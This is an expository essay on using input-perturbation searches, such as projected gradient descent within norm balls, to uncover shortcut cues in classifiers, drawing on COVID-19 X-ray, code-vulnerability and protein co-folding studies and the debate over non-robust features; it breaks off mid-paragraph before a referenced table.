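# Searching over input perturbations to find the cues a model uses, and what such a search assumes

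## Why testing for a suspected cue is not enough

A perturbation search is an automated search for a permitted input change that alters a machine-learning model's output. Security researchers use such searches to attack models. The same procedure might also show which properties of an input a model relies on, including ones nobody thought to check.

A search is needed because of how models learn. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories after training on examples that people have labeled with the correct category. Training adjusts the numbers inside the program until its outputs match the labels, so any property of the input that helps predict the label can end up influencing the output, even if it has nothing to do with the task. A classifier for chest X-rays might respond to cloudy patches in the lungs, as a radiologist would. It might also respond to the style of the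 letter "L" in the corner of the film, if most of the sick patients' films came from a hospital with its own style of lettering.

Here a cue is any property of the input that changes the model's output, whether or not people would consider it relevant. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the task its designers intended. If a model responds to both the cloudy patches and the letter, both are cues, but only the letter is a shortcut.

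Shortcuts are easy to miss because developers usually measure accuracy on held-out examples from the same collection as the training data, where the shortcut predicts the label as well as it did in training. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018) shows how well a shortcut can predict by itself. The study pooled X-rays from two hospital systems with different rates of pneumonia. A trivial model that ignored the images and ranked patients only by the average pneumonia rate at their hospital reached an AUC of 0.861. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) A neural network trained on the pooled images scored 0.931 on the same test and 0.815 at a third hospital system.

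### The COVID-19 X-ray classifiers

In the first months of the pandemic, several groups published classifiers that seemed to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt and audited models of this kind. They copied the published models' use of positive images from one source and negative images from another. Their positives were 408 X-rays from 262 patients, which a public repository had gathered from journal figures and websites. Their negatives were 112,120 X-rays from a single American hospital. Any systematic difference between the two sources, such as cropping or posture, then lines up perfectly with the diagnosis. Janizek told his department, the Allen School (2021), that under such "worst-case confounding" a system can learn to recognise datasets without learning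 any disease.

They trained a standard image network on this collection and tested it first on held-back images from the same sources, then on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. The model lost half of its predictive performance on the Spanish images. They then trained a model on the Spanish images and expected it to learn fewer shortcuts, because the positives and negatives came from one region. That model also did well on held-back Spanish images and badly on the original collection. The gap remained when they used simpler models, and when they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it.

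*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar case. A model trained on COVIDx, a popular public collection, scored an AUC of 1.00 on its own test images but only 0.57 to 0.61 on three outside datasets. A second model, whose positives and negatives came from the same hospitals in the same months, scored 0.78 on its own test images and 0.75 to 0.79 on outside data. The first model looked far better on the usual internal test, even though it did worse on outside data. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a similar pattern beyond the pandemic, with strong internal scores and marked external drops for a range of network designs across four large X-ray collections.

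A drop in performance at an outside hospital shows that something is wrong, but not which cues the model uses. DeGrave and colleagues first looked for the cues with saliency maps, which shade each part of an image by how much it contributes to the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted laterality markers (letters showing the patient's left or right side), arrows and other annotations, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. The team also trained a generator to turn negative images into positive-looking ones, and it altered markers and borders too. *RoentMod* and other later work also use this kind of audit.

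They then swapped the markers between one positive and one negative X-ray and measured the change in the model's log odds of COVID-19. The negative image's log odds rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. The positive image's log odds fell by 5.63, which divides the odds by about 280. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. By their reported p-values, none of these lowered the positive image's score more than the marker did, and only four raised the negative image's score more. Positive patients also tended to have their shoulders at the top border of the film, and moving a negative image's shoulders there raised its log odds by 6.57.

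Testing every model at a second hospital helps, but some shortcuts also work there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can identify a patient's sex, and the direction from which the X-ray beam came, at new hospitals as well as at the original one. If either correlates with COVID-19 in both places, a model can use it and still pass the test. Pohjonen, Stürenberg and colleagues (2022) point out more generally, in *Spectral decoupling for training transferable neural networks in medical imaging*, that an outside dataset may contain the same bias as the training data.

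### Naming a suspect and testing it

The marker swap is a targeted test, in which the tester names a suspected cue in advance, changes or removes it, and checks whether the output changes. Two studies from other fields show how much such tests can establish.

In *Towards Causal Deep Learning for Vulnerability Detection*, Rahman, Ceka and colleagues (2024) studied models that read source code and flag security flaws. Drawing on their knowledge of programming, they hypothesized that the models might respond to variable names and to API names, the names of ready-made functions that a program calls. Neither should determine the prediction, because a programmer can rename every variable in a function without changing what it does, and can add function calls in a place the program never reaches. They counted a feature as spurious if changing it kept the code's meaning intact but changed the model's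 prediction, and if the substituted names came from the training data. In one case, a model called CodeBERT gave a function with a memory leak a 95% probability of being vulnerable, but only 23% after a renaming.

Renaming variables at random left the scores of all three models unchanged on one dataset, Devign, and lowered them only slightly on another, Big-Vul. The researchers then gave vulnerable code variable names that were common in safe training examples and absent from vulnerable ones, and did the opposite for safe code. With the five most common such names, the F1 score of one model, UniXcoder, fell from 0.63 to 0.52 on Devign and from 0.38 to 0.18 on Big-Vul. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of flaws caught, and 1 is perfect.) Adding unreachable calls with API names typical of the opposite class lowered the score further, to 0.34 and 0.11, while random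 unreachable code lowered it by at most 0.02. Both suspected cues mattered, but a tester who had stopped at random renaming would have wrongly concluded that variable names did not. Even when a tester suspects the right cue, the result depends on how they change it.

The second study concerns co-folding models, which predict the shape of a protein together with the position of a small molecule, the ligand, bound to it. The best known, AlphaFold 3, places about 81% of ligands within 2 ångströms (two ten-billionths of a metre) of their true position on a standard benchmark, against 38% for the previous best method. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, asked whether such accuracy comes from the forces that hold a ligand in place. Unlike the test that renamed variables, theirs changed something that should matter a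 great deal and checked whether the output stayed the same.

Their main case was CDK2, a human enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. Eleven of its amino acids touch the ATP. The authors replaced all eleven in three ways: with glycine, which removes the side chains that hold the ATP; with phenylalanine, which fills the pocket with bulky, water-repelling rings; and with amino acids as unlike the originals as possible. All four models they tried kept the ATP in essentially the same position after the glycine change. With phenylalanine, two of the four left it entirely inside a pocket that should have had no room for it, and some of the predicted structures had overlapping atoms. The authors then ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 protein-ligand complexes. After each of the three changes, the model kept the ligand in the same position in more than half of the complexes it had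 originally predicted correctly.

The test assumes that the ligand should have moved, and Masters and colleagues checked this assumption with physical simulations. Unaltered CDK2 held its ATP with probability 0.61 in the simulations. The probability was still 0.42 with glycine in the pocket, but 0.00 with either of the other two changes. The glycine result is therefore weak evidence against the models, since the ligand might well have stayed, and the argument depends on the other two changes.

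They show that the models largely disregard the chemistry of the pocket, but what the models use instead has to be inferred. The authors suggest that a co-folding model relies on related sequences and known structures retrieved from databases, and that a handful of mutations probably doesn't change what is retrieved. Later work is consistent with this. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* (Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick, 2026) found that AlphaFold 3's predictions for single-chain proteins kept their overall fold on average even after disruptive mutations to 40% of the sequence. The predictions of ESMFold, which does not align related sequences, changed after far fewer mutations, though the two models differ in other ways too.

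### What a passed test leaves open

To test whether a model uses a suspected cue, the tester needs an edit that changes the cue and as little else as possible, and compares the model's outputs with and without the edit over many inputs. If the output changes, and a control shows that the editing itself did not cause the change, the model responds to that cue. If the output stays the same, the test rules out the cue, at least for the changes and inputs tried. Neither result gives information about cues that the edit left unchanged. An X-ray classifier could pass tests for markers, arrows and shoulder position and still depend on image contrast.

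Zhang and colleagues recount that an earlier group cropped the COVID-19 X-rays to the lungs, which removed the markers, but shortcuts remained. Zhang's group suspected contrast and sharpness, which vary with the machine and the hospital's image processing. A saliency map can highlight a letter in a corner, but it is a poor guide to cues like these, which are spread across the whole image. To build a detector for each cue, they randomly split 46,894 normal X-rays into two halves, altered the sharpness (or the contrast) of one half, and trained a network to tell the halves apart. Because all the X-rays were normal, the detectors could not learn signs of disease from them. When applied to COVIDx, the sharpness detector still separated positive from negative patients with an AUC of 0.84, and the contrast detector did so with an AUC of 0.81. On three collections assembled by medical professionals,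 the AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56, close to guessing.

Zhang and colleagues describe those three collections as free of intrinsic shortcuts, meaning shortcuts in the qualities of the image itself. Their tests support the narrower claim that the collections show little sign of the two shortcuts tested. They acknowledge that others may exist and propose building a new detector whenever somebody suspects one. This is sensible, but it leaves shortcuts that nobody suspects untested.

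In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek advise researchers to work with clinicians to identify the confounders a model might rely on. This would help researchers test for more cues, but only for cues that somebody has thought of. Rahman and colleagues confirmed both of their hypotheses and leave the discovery of further spurious features to future work.

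### Searching without a named suspect

In a perturbation search, a program tries many changes to the input and keeps those that alter the output most, without the tester naming a cue. A person then works out what those changes have in common. The tester hopes that some of them involve a cue nobody would have thought to test for.

Masters and colleagues describe an earlier search of this sort, against AlphaFold 2, and contrast it with their own hand-built tests. The researchers looked for mutations that shifted the predicted structure as far as possible, while keeping the mutated sequence similar to the original on BLOSUM, a standard scale of how readily one amino acid stands in for another. They did not have to say which amino acids they suspected. They did have to settle a good deal before the program could start, as anyone who runs such a search must:

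- The starting inputs. A search explores the surroundings of particular proteins or particular X-rays, and what it finds there may not hold for others.
- The perturbation set, which is the collection of changes the search may make. A search that may alter only the pixels inside the lungs will never find a laterality marker.
- A rule for when the correct answer is unchanged. Without one, a changed output is not yet a mistake. In the AlphaFold 2 search, similarity on BLOSUM did this work. The glycine test on CDK2 shows how an expert's expectation about the correct answer can turn out shakier than it looked.
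- The quantity to maximise. The AlphaFold 2 search maximised movement in the predicted structure. A search with that goal would pass over the failure in the co-folding models, where the trouble is that the output does not move.
- The search method. Random renaming and carefully chosen renaming are both ways of renaming variables, and only the second moved the code models' scores by much.

Each of these choices can bring in an assumption about which features matter, even though the tester hasn't named a cue. The following sections cover them in turn, beginning with a search that may make any small change to an input.

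## Setting up and running a search within a norm ball

The most common perturbation search restricts only the size of a change. The tester picks a norm, which is a numerical measure of size, and a limit, and the program may make any change within that limit. The permitted changes form a norm ball.

The method dates from 2013, when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change that would make an image classifier output a wrong label of their choosing. Computing this change exactly is infeasible for a neural network, so they approximated it with a general-purpose optimisation routine. The search worked on every image and every network they tried. AlexNet labelled a series of altered pictures "ostrich", although the changes were hardly visible. They called the altered images adversarial examples. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026),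 in *Lipschitz Thinking*, credit Biggio and colleagues with independently finding the same weakness in work on computer security.

Random changes reduce a classifier's accuracy far less than changes found by a search. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and the classifier still got 51% right. The changes found by their search were about a sixteenth as strong and reduced accuracy to zero.

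### Measuring the size of a change

To a program, an image is a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel, or three per pixel in colour. A change is another list of the same length, which the program adds to the first. Three measures of its size matter here:

- The ℓ∞ size ("l-infinity") is the largest change to any single number. A limit of 8/255 lets every number move, but none by more than 8 of the 255 steps on the usual brightness scale.
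- The ℓ2 size is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. One number may move a long way if the others barely move.
- The ℓ0 size is a count of the numbers that changed, however far each one moved. (Strictly speaking it isn't a norm, but researchers treat it as one.)

A change that is small by one of these measures can be very large by another. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour photographs in ten categories, consists of 3,072 numbers. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, changing all of them by 8/255 gives an ℓ∞ size of 0.03, an ℓ2 size of 1.74 and the largest possible ℓ0 size. Changing a single number by 0.5 gives an ℓ0 size of only 1 and an ℓ2 size of 0.5, but an ℓ∞ size about sixteen times the 8/255 limit.

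Most work uses the ℓ∞ norm. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues for it on the grounds that digital images discard differences finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier shouldn't respond to a change that is smaller than that at every pixel. This argument makes no assumption about which features matter, but it doesn't cover the usual limit of 8/255. For limits of that size, researchers rely on the claim that the altered image looks the same to a person and therefore keeps its correct label.

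### Projected gradient descent, step by step

Szegedy and colleagues fixed the wrong label and minimised the change. Most later searches fix the size of the change and look for the worst result within it. They measure "worst" by the loss, a number that rises as the model gives less probability to the correct answer. For an input x with correct label y, the search tries to

maximise L(x + δ, y) over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

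where L is the loss, ‖δ‖ is the size of the change and ε (epsilon) is the limit. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, still defines adversarial examples this way.

No program can try every change in the ball, so the search follows the gradient, a list that gives, for each input number, how fast the loss would rise if that number rose slightly. The procedure used to train a network can also compute this list quickly.

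Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method uses the gradient once, moving every input number by the full ε, up if that raises the loss and down if not. They argued that one step is often enough because networks behave much like linear models, which multiply each input number by a weight and add up the results. If there are n input numbers and the weights have average size m, the step moves a linear model's output by ε × m × n. The perturbation's ℓ∞ size stays at ε however many inputs there are, so thousands of invisible changes to a large image can add up to a large change in the output.

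For a linear classifier with two categories, this single step is the worst possible change in the ball. In a model that classified handwritten digits as 3 or 7, it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that a person looking at the change would not readily connect it with the difference between a 3 and a 7. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to identify a model's cues this way, because the model was simple and the search found the worst possible change.

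In a deep network the gradient changes as the input moves, so several small steps usually do better than one large one. This is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the standard search. The ℓ∞ version goes like this:

1. Start at the original input, usually after adding a small random change from inside the ball.
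2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current input.
3. Move every number by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Project back into the ball. Any number now more than ε from its original value returns to the limit, and any number outside the valid brightness range returns to the edge of that range.
5. Repeat from the second step a set number of times. A thorough tester also restarts from other random points and keeps the worst result.

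In symbols, one round is

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y))),

where ∇L is the gradient and Π is the projection. (The word "descent" is left over from optimisation, where programs usually minimise. Here the loss goes up.)

The settings have hardly changed since 2017, when Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255 and seven steps of 2/255. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, use the same limit and step size with ten steps, and a limit of 4/255 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Four steps of 2/255 are enough to reach the 8/255 limit from the original image, and the remaining steps let the search change direction inside the ball.

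An ℓ2 search scales the gradient to a fixed length instead of taking its signs, so input numbers with larger gradients change more. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, used a limit of 2.5 and steps of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. That ball contains every change the 8/255 search could make. The main public leaderboard for robust models uses an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, a fifth of Nakkiran's. An ℓ0 search can't simply follow the gradient, because the ℓ0 norm counts the changed input numbers and so takes only whole-number values. With a limit of one, the search can try changing each input number in turn.

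To check how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The final losses for each image were nearly the same, with no extreme outliers, which they took as evidence that no other gradient-based method would do much better. The endpoints were far apart, though, and the changes pointed in almost unrelated directions. Any one of these changes is enough for an attacker, but finding cues is harder because each run returns one of many changes that work about equally well, and the objective doesn't favour those a person could interpret.

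### How well current models hold up

The usual defence is adversarial training, which runs the search on each training image and trains the model to give the perturbed image its original label. Researchers then report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every permitted change. In practice they estimate it with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and the estimate is too high if all four fail on an input that some other permitted change would cause the model to misclassify.

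The CIFAR figures below come from the RobustBench leaderboard as of April 2026. The ImageNet figure is the best result from *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026), which checked four strong models on 1,000 images.

| Benchmark and model | ℓ∞ limit | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 8/255 | 94.78% | 0.0% |
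| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' method | 8/255 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, best known | 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories), best known | 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, best of the four | 4/255 | 79.7% | 62.3% |

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) hold the CIFAR-10 record for robust accuracy with the work in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained on 300 million synthetic images, and they predict that robust accuracy would plateau near 90% even with more computing power. A later entry first scored 75.28%, but a stronger attack reduced its score to 73.10%. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones of the same or similar design. The robust models were less accurate on unaltered images, by an average of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points depending on the benchmark.

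A robustness figure also depends on how the size of a perturbation is measured. *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (2022) reports on an ImageNet model that classified 74.82% of unaltered images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 69.66% under an ℓ2 attack and 46.96% under an ℓ∞ attack, though each figure also depends on the limit on perturbation size. An attack that varied the measure from pixel to pixel reduced accuracy to 39.36%.

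For an ordinary model, an ℓ∞ search at the usual limit succeeds on practically every image. Success alone therefore doesn't show whether the model uses a shortcut, and a tester has to look at what the search changed.

A model can withstand small perturbations and still classify images differently from people, so high robust accuracy is also weak evidence that it uses the cues people use. Reznik and colleagues built images to make pairs of robust classifiers disagree, then showed them to 60 people and 17 other robust models. A model's choice matched a participant's 67.3% of the time on average, while two participants agreed 81.3% of the time.

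### A worked example: the hospital marker

A small invented classifier shows how much the measure of size affects what a search finds. It scores a chest X-ray as

1 × pathology + 3 × marker + 0.01 × (the sum of 10,000 texture pixels),

and reports disease if the score is above zero. Every input lies between −1 and 1. Pathology is +1 if the lungs show disease and −1 if they don't. The marker is +1 if the film carries the lettering of a hospital that treats many sick patients, and −1 otherwise. Each texture pixel is 0.01 in a typical diseased patient and −0.01 in a typical healthy one, a difference too faint to see.

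A diseased patient from that hospital scores 1 + 3 + 1 = 5, and the classifier is right. A diseased patient whose film lacks the marker scores 1 − 3 + 1 = −1, so the classifier misses the disease. A healthy patient with the marker scores −1 + 3 − 1 = 1 and gets a false alarm. The marker is the cue that harms patients, so a useful search should reveal it to the tester.

For the patient who scored 5, we run an ℓ∞ search with ε = 0.05 and steps of 0.0125, starting from the unaltered film. Raising any input raises the score, so each step lowers all 10,002 inputs, which reduces the score by 1.3. Over four steps the score falls from 5 to 3.7, 2.4, 1.1 and finally −0.2, and the classifier then labels the patient healthy. The texture pixels account for 5.0 of the total drop of 5.2, the marker for 0.15 and pathology for 0.05.

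In this result, all 10,002 inputs, including the marker, have moved by the same amount, 0.05. The gradient was 300 times steeper for the marker than for a texture pixel, but the search used only the gradient's signs, which discarded that difference. Even if the tester forbids any change to the marker, the search flips the answer, with a final score of −0.05. A different limit wouldn't help much, because the marker accounts for 3/104 of the change in score at any ε small enough to keep the inputs in range.

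By contrast, an ℓ0 search that can change only one input, by any amount within its range, finds the marker at once, because no other single input can flip the answer. Moving the marker from 1 to −1 lowers the score by 6, to −1. Reversing pathology lowers it by only 2, and changing any one texture pixel lowers it by at most about 0.01.

An ℓ2 search also points to the marker, because it moves each input in proportion to its weight. The table compares the three.

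| Search | Movement from marker | Movement from pathology | Movement from texture | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, limit 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 5.0 | −0.2 |
| ℓ2, limit 1.6 | 4.34 | 0.48 | 0.48 | −0.3 |
| ℓ0, one input | 6 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

These results are all true. The classifier does respond to texture, which in this example is a non-robust feature, meaning a pattern that predicts the label but that a small change can reverse. The ℓ∞ search finds this cue but barely reveals the dangerous one.

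This happens because the limit is small compared with how much the marker varies between patients, but large compared with how much the texture varies. The marker differs by 2 between a film that has it and one that doesn't, and the search may change it by 0.05, a fortieth of that. A texture pixel differs by only 0.02 between typical sick and healthy patients, so the same limit allows a change two and a half times as large as that difference. Across real patients, the marker can change the score by 6 and the texture by only 2. Using a single limit for every input treats a change of 0.05 as equally small wherever it occurs. This makes it easy for the search to find faint cues spread over many pixels and hard to find a bold cue in one place, even though the tester hasn't named any cue.

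The ℓ0 search has the opposite bias and would miss the texture entirely, even if the classifier used nothing else. The example also makes this search look more effective than it is by giving the marker its own input. On a real film, the letter covers many pixels, so changing only one would leave it readable. As the limit rises, trying every combination soon becomes impossible, since 10,002 inputs already form about 50 million pairs. A tester could allow changes to one compact patch about the size of a letter, but would probably think of that only after suspecting the lettering.

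## What norm-ball searches find: the non-robust features account

Suppose an ℓ∞ search alters a photograph of a dog so that an ordinary classifier outputs "frog". The alteration looks like faint noise, and it could work for either of two reasons. The classifier may have a defect near this photograph, in which case the noise has nothing to do with frogs. Or real photographs of frogs may contain a similar pattern, too faint for people to notice, which the classifier learned because it helps predict the label. In that case, the search reveals a property of the data.

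Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued for the second explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They tested it by training new classifiers on images whose labels matched only the noise.

### What makes a feature non-robust

Ilyas and colleagues use the word "feature" broadly, for any function f that turns an input into a number, such as a measure of how furry an animal looks. They rescale each feature so that it has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With two classes, the label y is +1 or −1, and a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

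E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ above zero,

where E is the average over the data. A useful feature is also robustly useful if it still predicts the label after a search has made every input as misleading as it can:

E[min y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ above zero,

where the minimum is over all changes δ in the perturbation set Δ(x). A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second, even with γ set to zero.

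This definition includes the perturbation set, so a feature is robust or non-robust only relative to the changes the tester permits. For the invented X-ray classifier from the previous section, suppose the hospital marker agrees with the diagnosis on 90% of films, and the average of the 10,000 texture pixels, rescaled to +1 or −1, agrees on all of them. The table gives the average of y · f(x) for each cue.

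| Cue | Unaltered films | After an ℓ∞ search, limit 0.05 | After an ℓ0 search, one input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker | 0.80 | 0.755 | −1 |
| Texture | 1 | −4 | 0.99 |

For the same films, the marker is robust and the texture non-robust under the ℓ∞ search, and the reverse holds under the ℓ0 search. A robust cue can still be illegitimate, since the marker is a shortcut whichever search the tester runs.

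Ordinary training does not distinguish between the two kinds of feature, so a visible tail has no advantage over an invisible pattern that predicts the label equally well.

### Training on images that look mislabelled

To find out whether the noise contains predictive patterns, Ilyas and colleagues built a new training set:

1. Take a training image, say of a dog, and pick a target class, say "frog".
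2. Run projected gradient descent until an ordinary classifier outputs "frog", keeping the change within a small ℓ2 ball (a limit of 0.5 for CIFAR-10).
3. Store the altered image with the label "frog".
4. Repeat for the whole training set, train a new classifier on the result, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

The new training set looks to a person like a set of mislabelled photographs. In one version, the researchers picked each target class at random. In the other, they always picked the next class on the list, so every dog was labelled "frog" and every frog "horse". They did this for CIFAR-10 and for Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet sorted into nine kinds of animal.

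| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, next class on the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The new classifiers had learned to recognise real dogs and frogs from images whose labels looked wrong to a person. They also scored 55% (random) and 44% (next class) on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set, so the patterns were not specific to the original test images.

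The next-class version is more informative because its visible features point to the wrong answer. A classifier that had learned from them would label a test photograph of a dog "frog" and get almost every test image wrong. On CIFAR-10, the new classifier gave the correct label 43.7% of the time and the next label on the list only 16.2% of the time. Ilyas and colleagues then made the perturbations with an adversarially trained classifier, which should depend much less on faint patterns. The new classifier trained on these images gave the correct label for only 5.8% of test images and the next label for 65.5%. Without useful patterns in the perturbations, it had learned from the visible features instead.

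### Trying to remove the faint patterns

Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set that was meant to contain only robust features. They started from an adversarially trained classifier and treated the numbers in its last layer before the output as the features it uses. For each training image x, they took an unrelated image and altered it until it produced nearly the same numbers as x, by minimising

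‖g(xᵣ) − g(x)‖₂,

where g gives the last-layer numbers and xᵣ is the altered image. They gave xᵣ the label of x. Since they had picked the starting image at random, whatever was left of it had no relation to that label.

A classifier trained on these images without adversarial training scored 85.4% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. Its robust accuracy at an ℓ2 limit of 0.25 was 48.2%, compared with 4.5% for a classifier trained the same way on the original images. Training on a set built with an ordinary classifier instead gave a robust accuracy of 0.8%. The training procedure was the same each time, so at least part of the vulnerability must depend on the data.

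Later tests have weakened this result. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with an ℓ∞ search at the usual limit of 8/255. The classifier trained on the "robust" images kept only 2.0% accuracy, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained one. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) had also found little robustness under AutoAttack, and concluded that the vulnerability can't come from the data alone.

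Crawford and colleagues interpret the same gap differently. They repeated the construction with the classifier trained on the "robust" images. The new images looked like those built from an ordinary classifier, which suggests that non-robust features had returned. This fits the hypothesis in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) that non-robust features respond to small patterns entangled with the larger ones people recognise. If so, this method can't filter the small patterns out of a set of images, and the gap doesn't count against Ilyas and colleagues' main claim.

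### Transfer, and a mismatch between two distances

A perturbation made for one classifier often fools another that somebody trained separately. This is easier to explain if both classifiers learned the same faint patterns than if perturbations exploit accidental defects. Ilyas and colleagues tested the shared-pattern explanation by training five network designs on the next-class CIFAR-10 images, whose perturbations came from a ResNet-50 network. ResNet-50's perturbations more often fooled normally trained versions of the designs that learned more from these images. This result supports the explanation, but five designs provide only modest evidence.

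They also give a mathematical model of the problem. Inputs from the two classes form two bell-shaped clouds with the same shape and opposite centres, wide in some directions and narrow in others. The most accurate classifier for such data measures a change relative to the width of the cloud in each direction. If the width along direction i is σᵢ, the squared size of a change δ is

δ₁²/σ₁² + δ₂²/σ₂² + … + δ_d²/σ_d².

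An ℓ2 search measures the same change by ordinary distance, which ignores the cloud's width in each direction. In a narrow direction, a change can be tiny by ordinary distance but enormous by the classifier's measure, and the search raises the loss by making such changes. The texture pixels in the hospital example are narrow directions. Ilyas and colleagues prove that, for a given total variance, a search adds least to the loss when the cloud is equally wide in all directions, which makes the two measures proportional. Their proof penalizes larger changes instead of setting a strict limit on their size.

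In this model, adversarial training blends the two measures, giving the tester's measure more weight as the limit rises. Ilyas and colleagues compare adversarial training to imposing a prior, or advance assumption, on the features a classifier learns.

### Objections to the relabelling experiments

The online journal Distill published a set of comments on the paper in August 2019, with replies. One was about the randomly relabelled images. When a search pushes an image towards "cat", it may add a trace of visible cat as well as invisible patterns, and a new classifier could learn from the trace. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) estimated that robust features could account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the new classifier's 88% accuracy.

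Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accept that this leakage can happen and explain it with a single feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. If the labels are random, the feature has no correlation with them at first. A search with a limit of 0.1 moves the feature towards the assigned label each time, which creates a correlation of 0.1 that a classifier can learn from. But if every cat is labelled "dog" and every dog "cat", the correlation starts at −1 and the search can raise it only to −0.9, so a classifier would still learn the wrong answer from the visible feature. Leakage therefore can't explain the 43.7% in the next-class version, and Goh agreed that the main thesis was unaffected.

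Another complaint was about the definition of non-robust features. Goh's second comment, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), describes a feature built by adding a useful, robust one to a useless, fragile one. The sum can count as useful and non-robust, even though everything predictive in it is robust. Nakkiran went further and called the definition vacuous, because under it every data distribution has non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their formal definition permits such combinations, but argue that their experiments rule them out as the explanation. If they were the explanation, a search would flip only the useless part of the sum, and a classifier trained on the results would link the predictive part to the wrong label and fail on real images. This seems to me a sound defence of the experiments, but the definition still needs repair.

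### Perturbations that teach nothing

Nakkiran's main objection was experimental. An ordinary search for "airplane" might make a photograph of a dog slightly bluer, because airplanes usually appear against the sky. Nakkiran wanted perturbations without any such content. He trained ten extra classifiers on CIFAR-10, identical to the target except for their random starting weights, and ran a search that minimised

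L(f, x, t) + the average of L(fᵢ, x, y),

where f is the target classifier, t is the wrong label, the fᵢ are the ten extra classifiers and y is the correct label. The search had to fool one classifier while the other ten kept giving the right answer.

The perturbations fooled the target 98.6% of the time, almost as often as those from an ordinary ℓ∞ search (99.6%). But they made a new classifier output the same wrong label only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the ordinary ones. A new classifier also learned almost nothing about real images from them. When Nakkiran repeated the next-class experiment with these perturbations, the classifier's accuracy on the ordinary test set was 2.5%, compared with 23.7% for ordinary ℓ∞ perturbations. He concluded that whether adversarial examples are features or bugs "depends on how you find them".

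Nakkiran also showed that a classifier can be fragile when the data contain no faint patterns. The images are all black or all white, with a little random noise in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple rule separates black from white even when a search may change every pixel by 0.9, on a scale where black is −1 and white is 1. He trained a network on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. Changing each pixel by 0.01 then flipped its classification of almost every test image. The network had still been robust after a single pass through the data, so the fragility probably came from memorising the wrong labels. A tester would be wrong to take this perturbation for a cue in the data.

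Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, not all, and that repairing defects in classifiers will therefore not remove the problem. They added that Nakkiran's results support the link between transfer and features, because a model trained on perturbations that don't transfer doesn't learn useful features from them. I find this a convincing defence of their thesis, but it is less help to somebody searching for cues, who has one perturbation and needs to know whether it comes from a useful feature.

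Crawford and colleagues have since proposed a way to tell whether a perturbation exploits a peculiarity of one classifier. They train four more copies of the classifier from different random starting weights and measure how far the perturbation moves the copies' average output. They divide this by the typical difference in that output between real images of the two classes. A score near 0 means that the perturbation does exploit such a peculiarity, and a score near 1 means that the copies treat the altered image much like a real member of the other class. The table gives the share of successful perturbations that scored below 0.1 on CIFAR-10.

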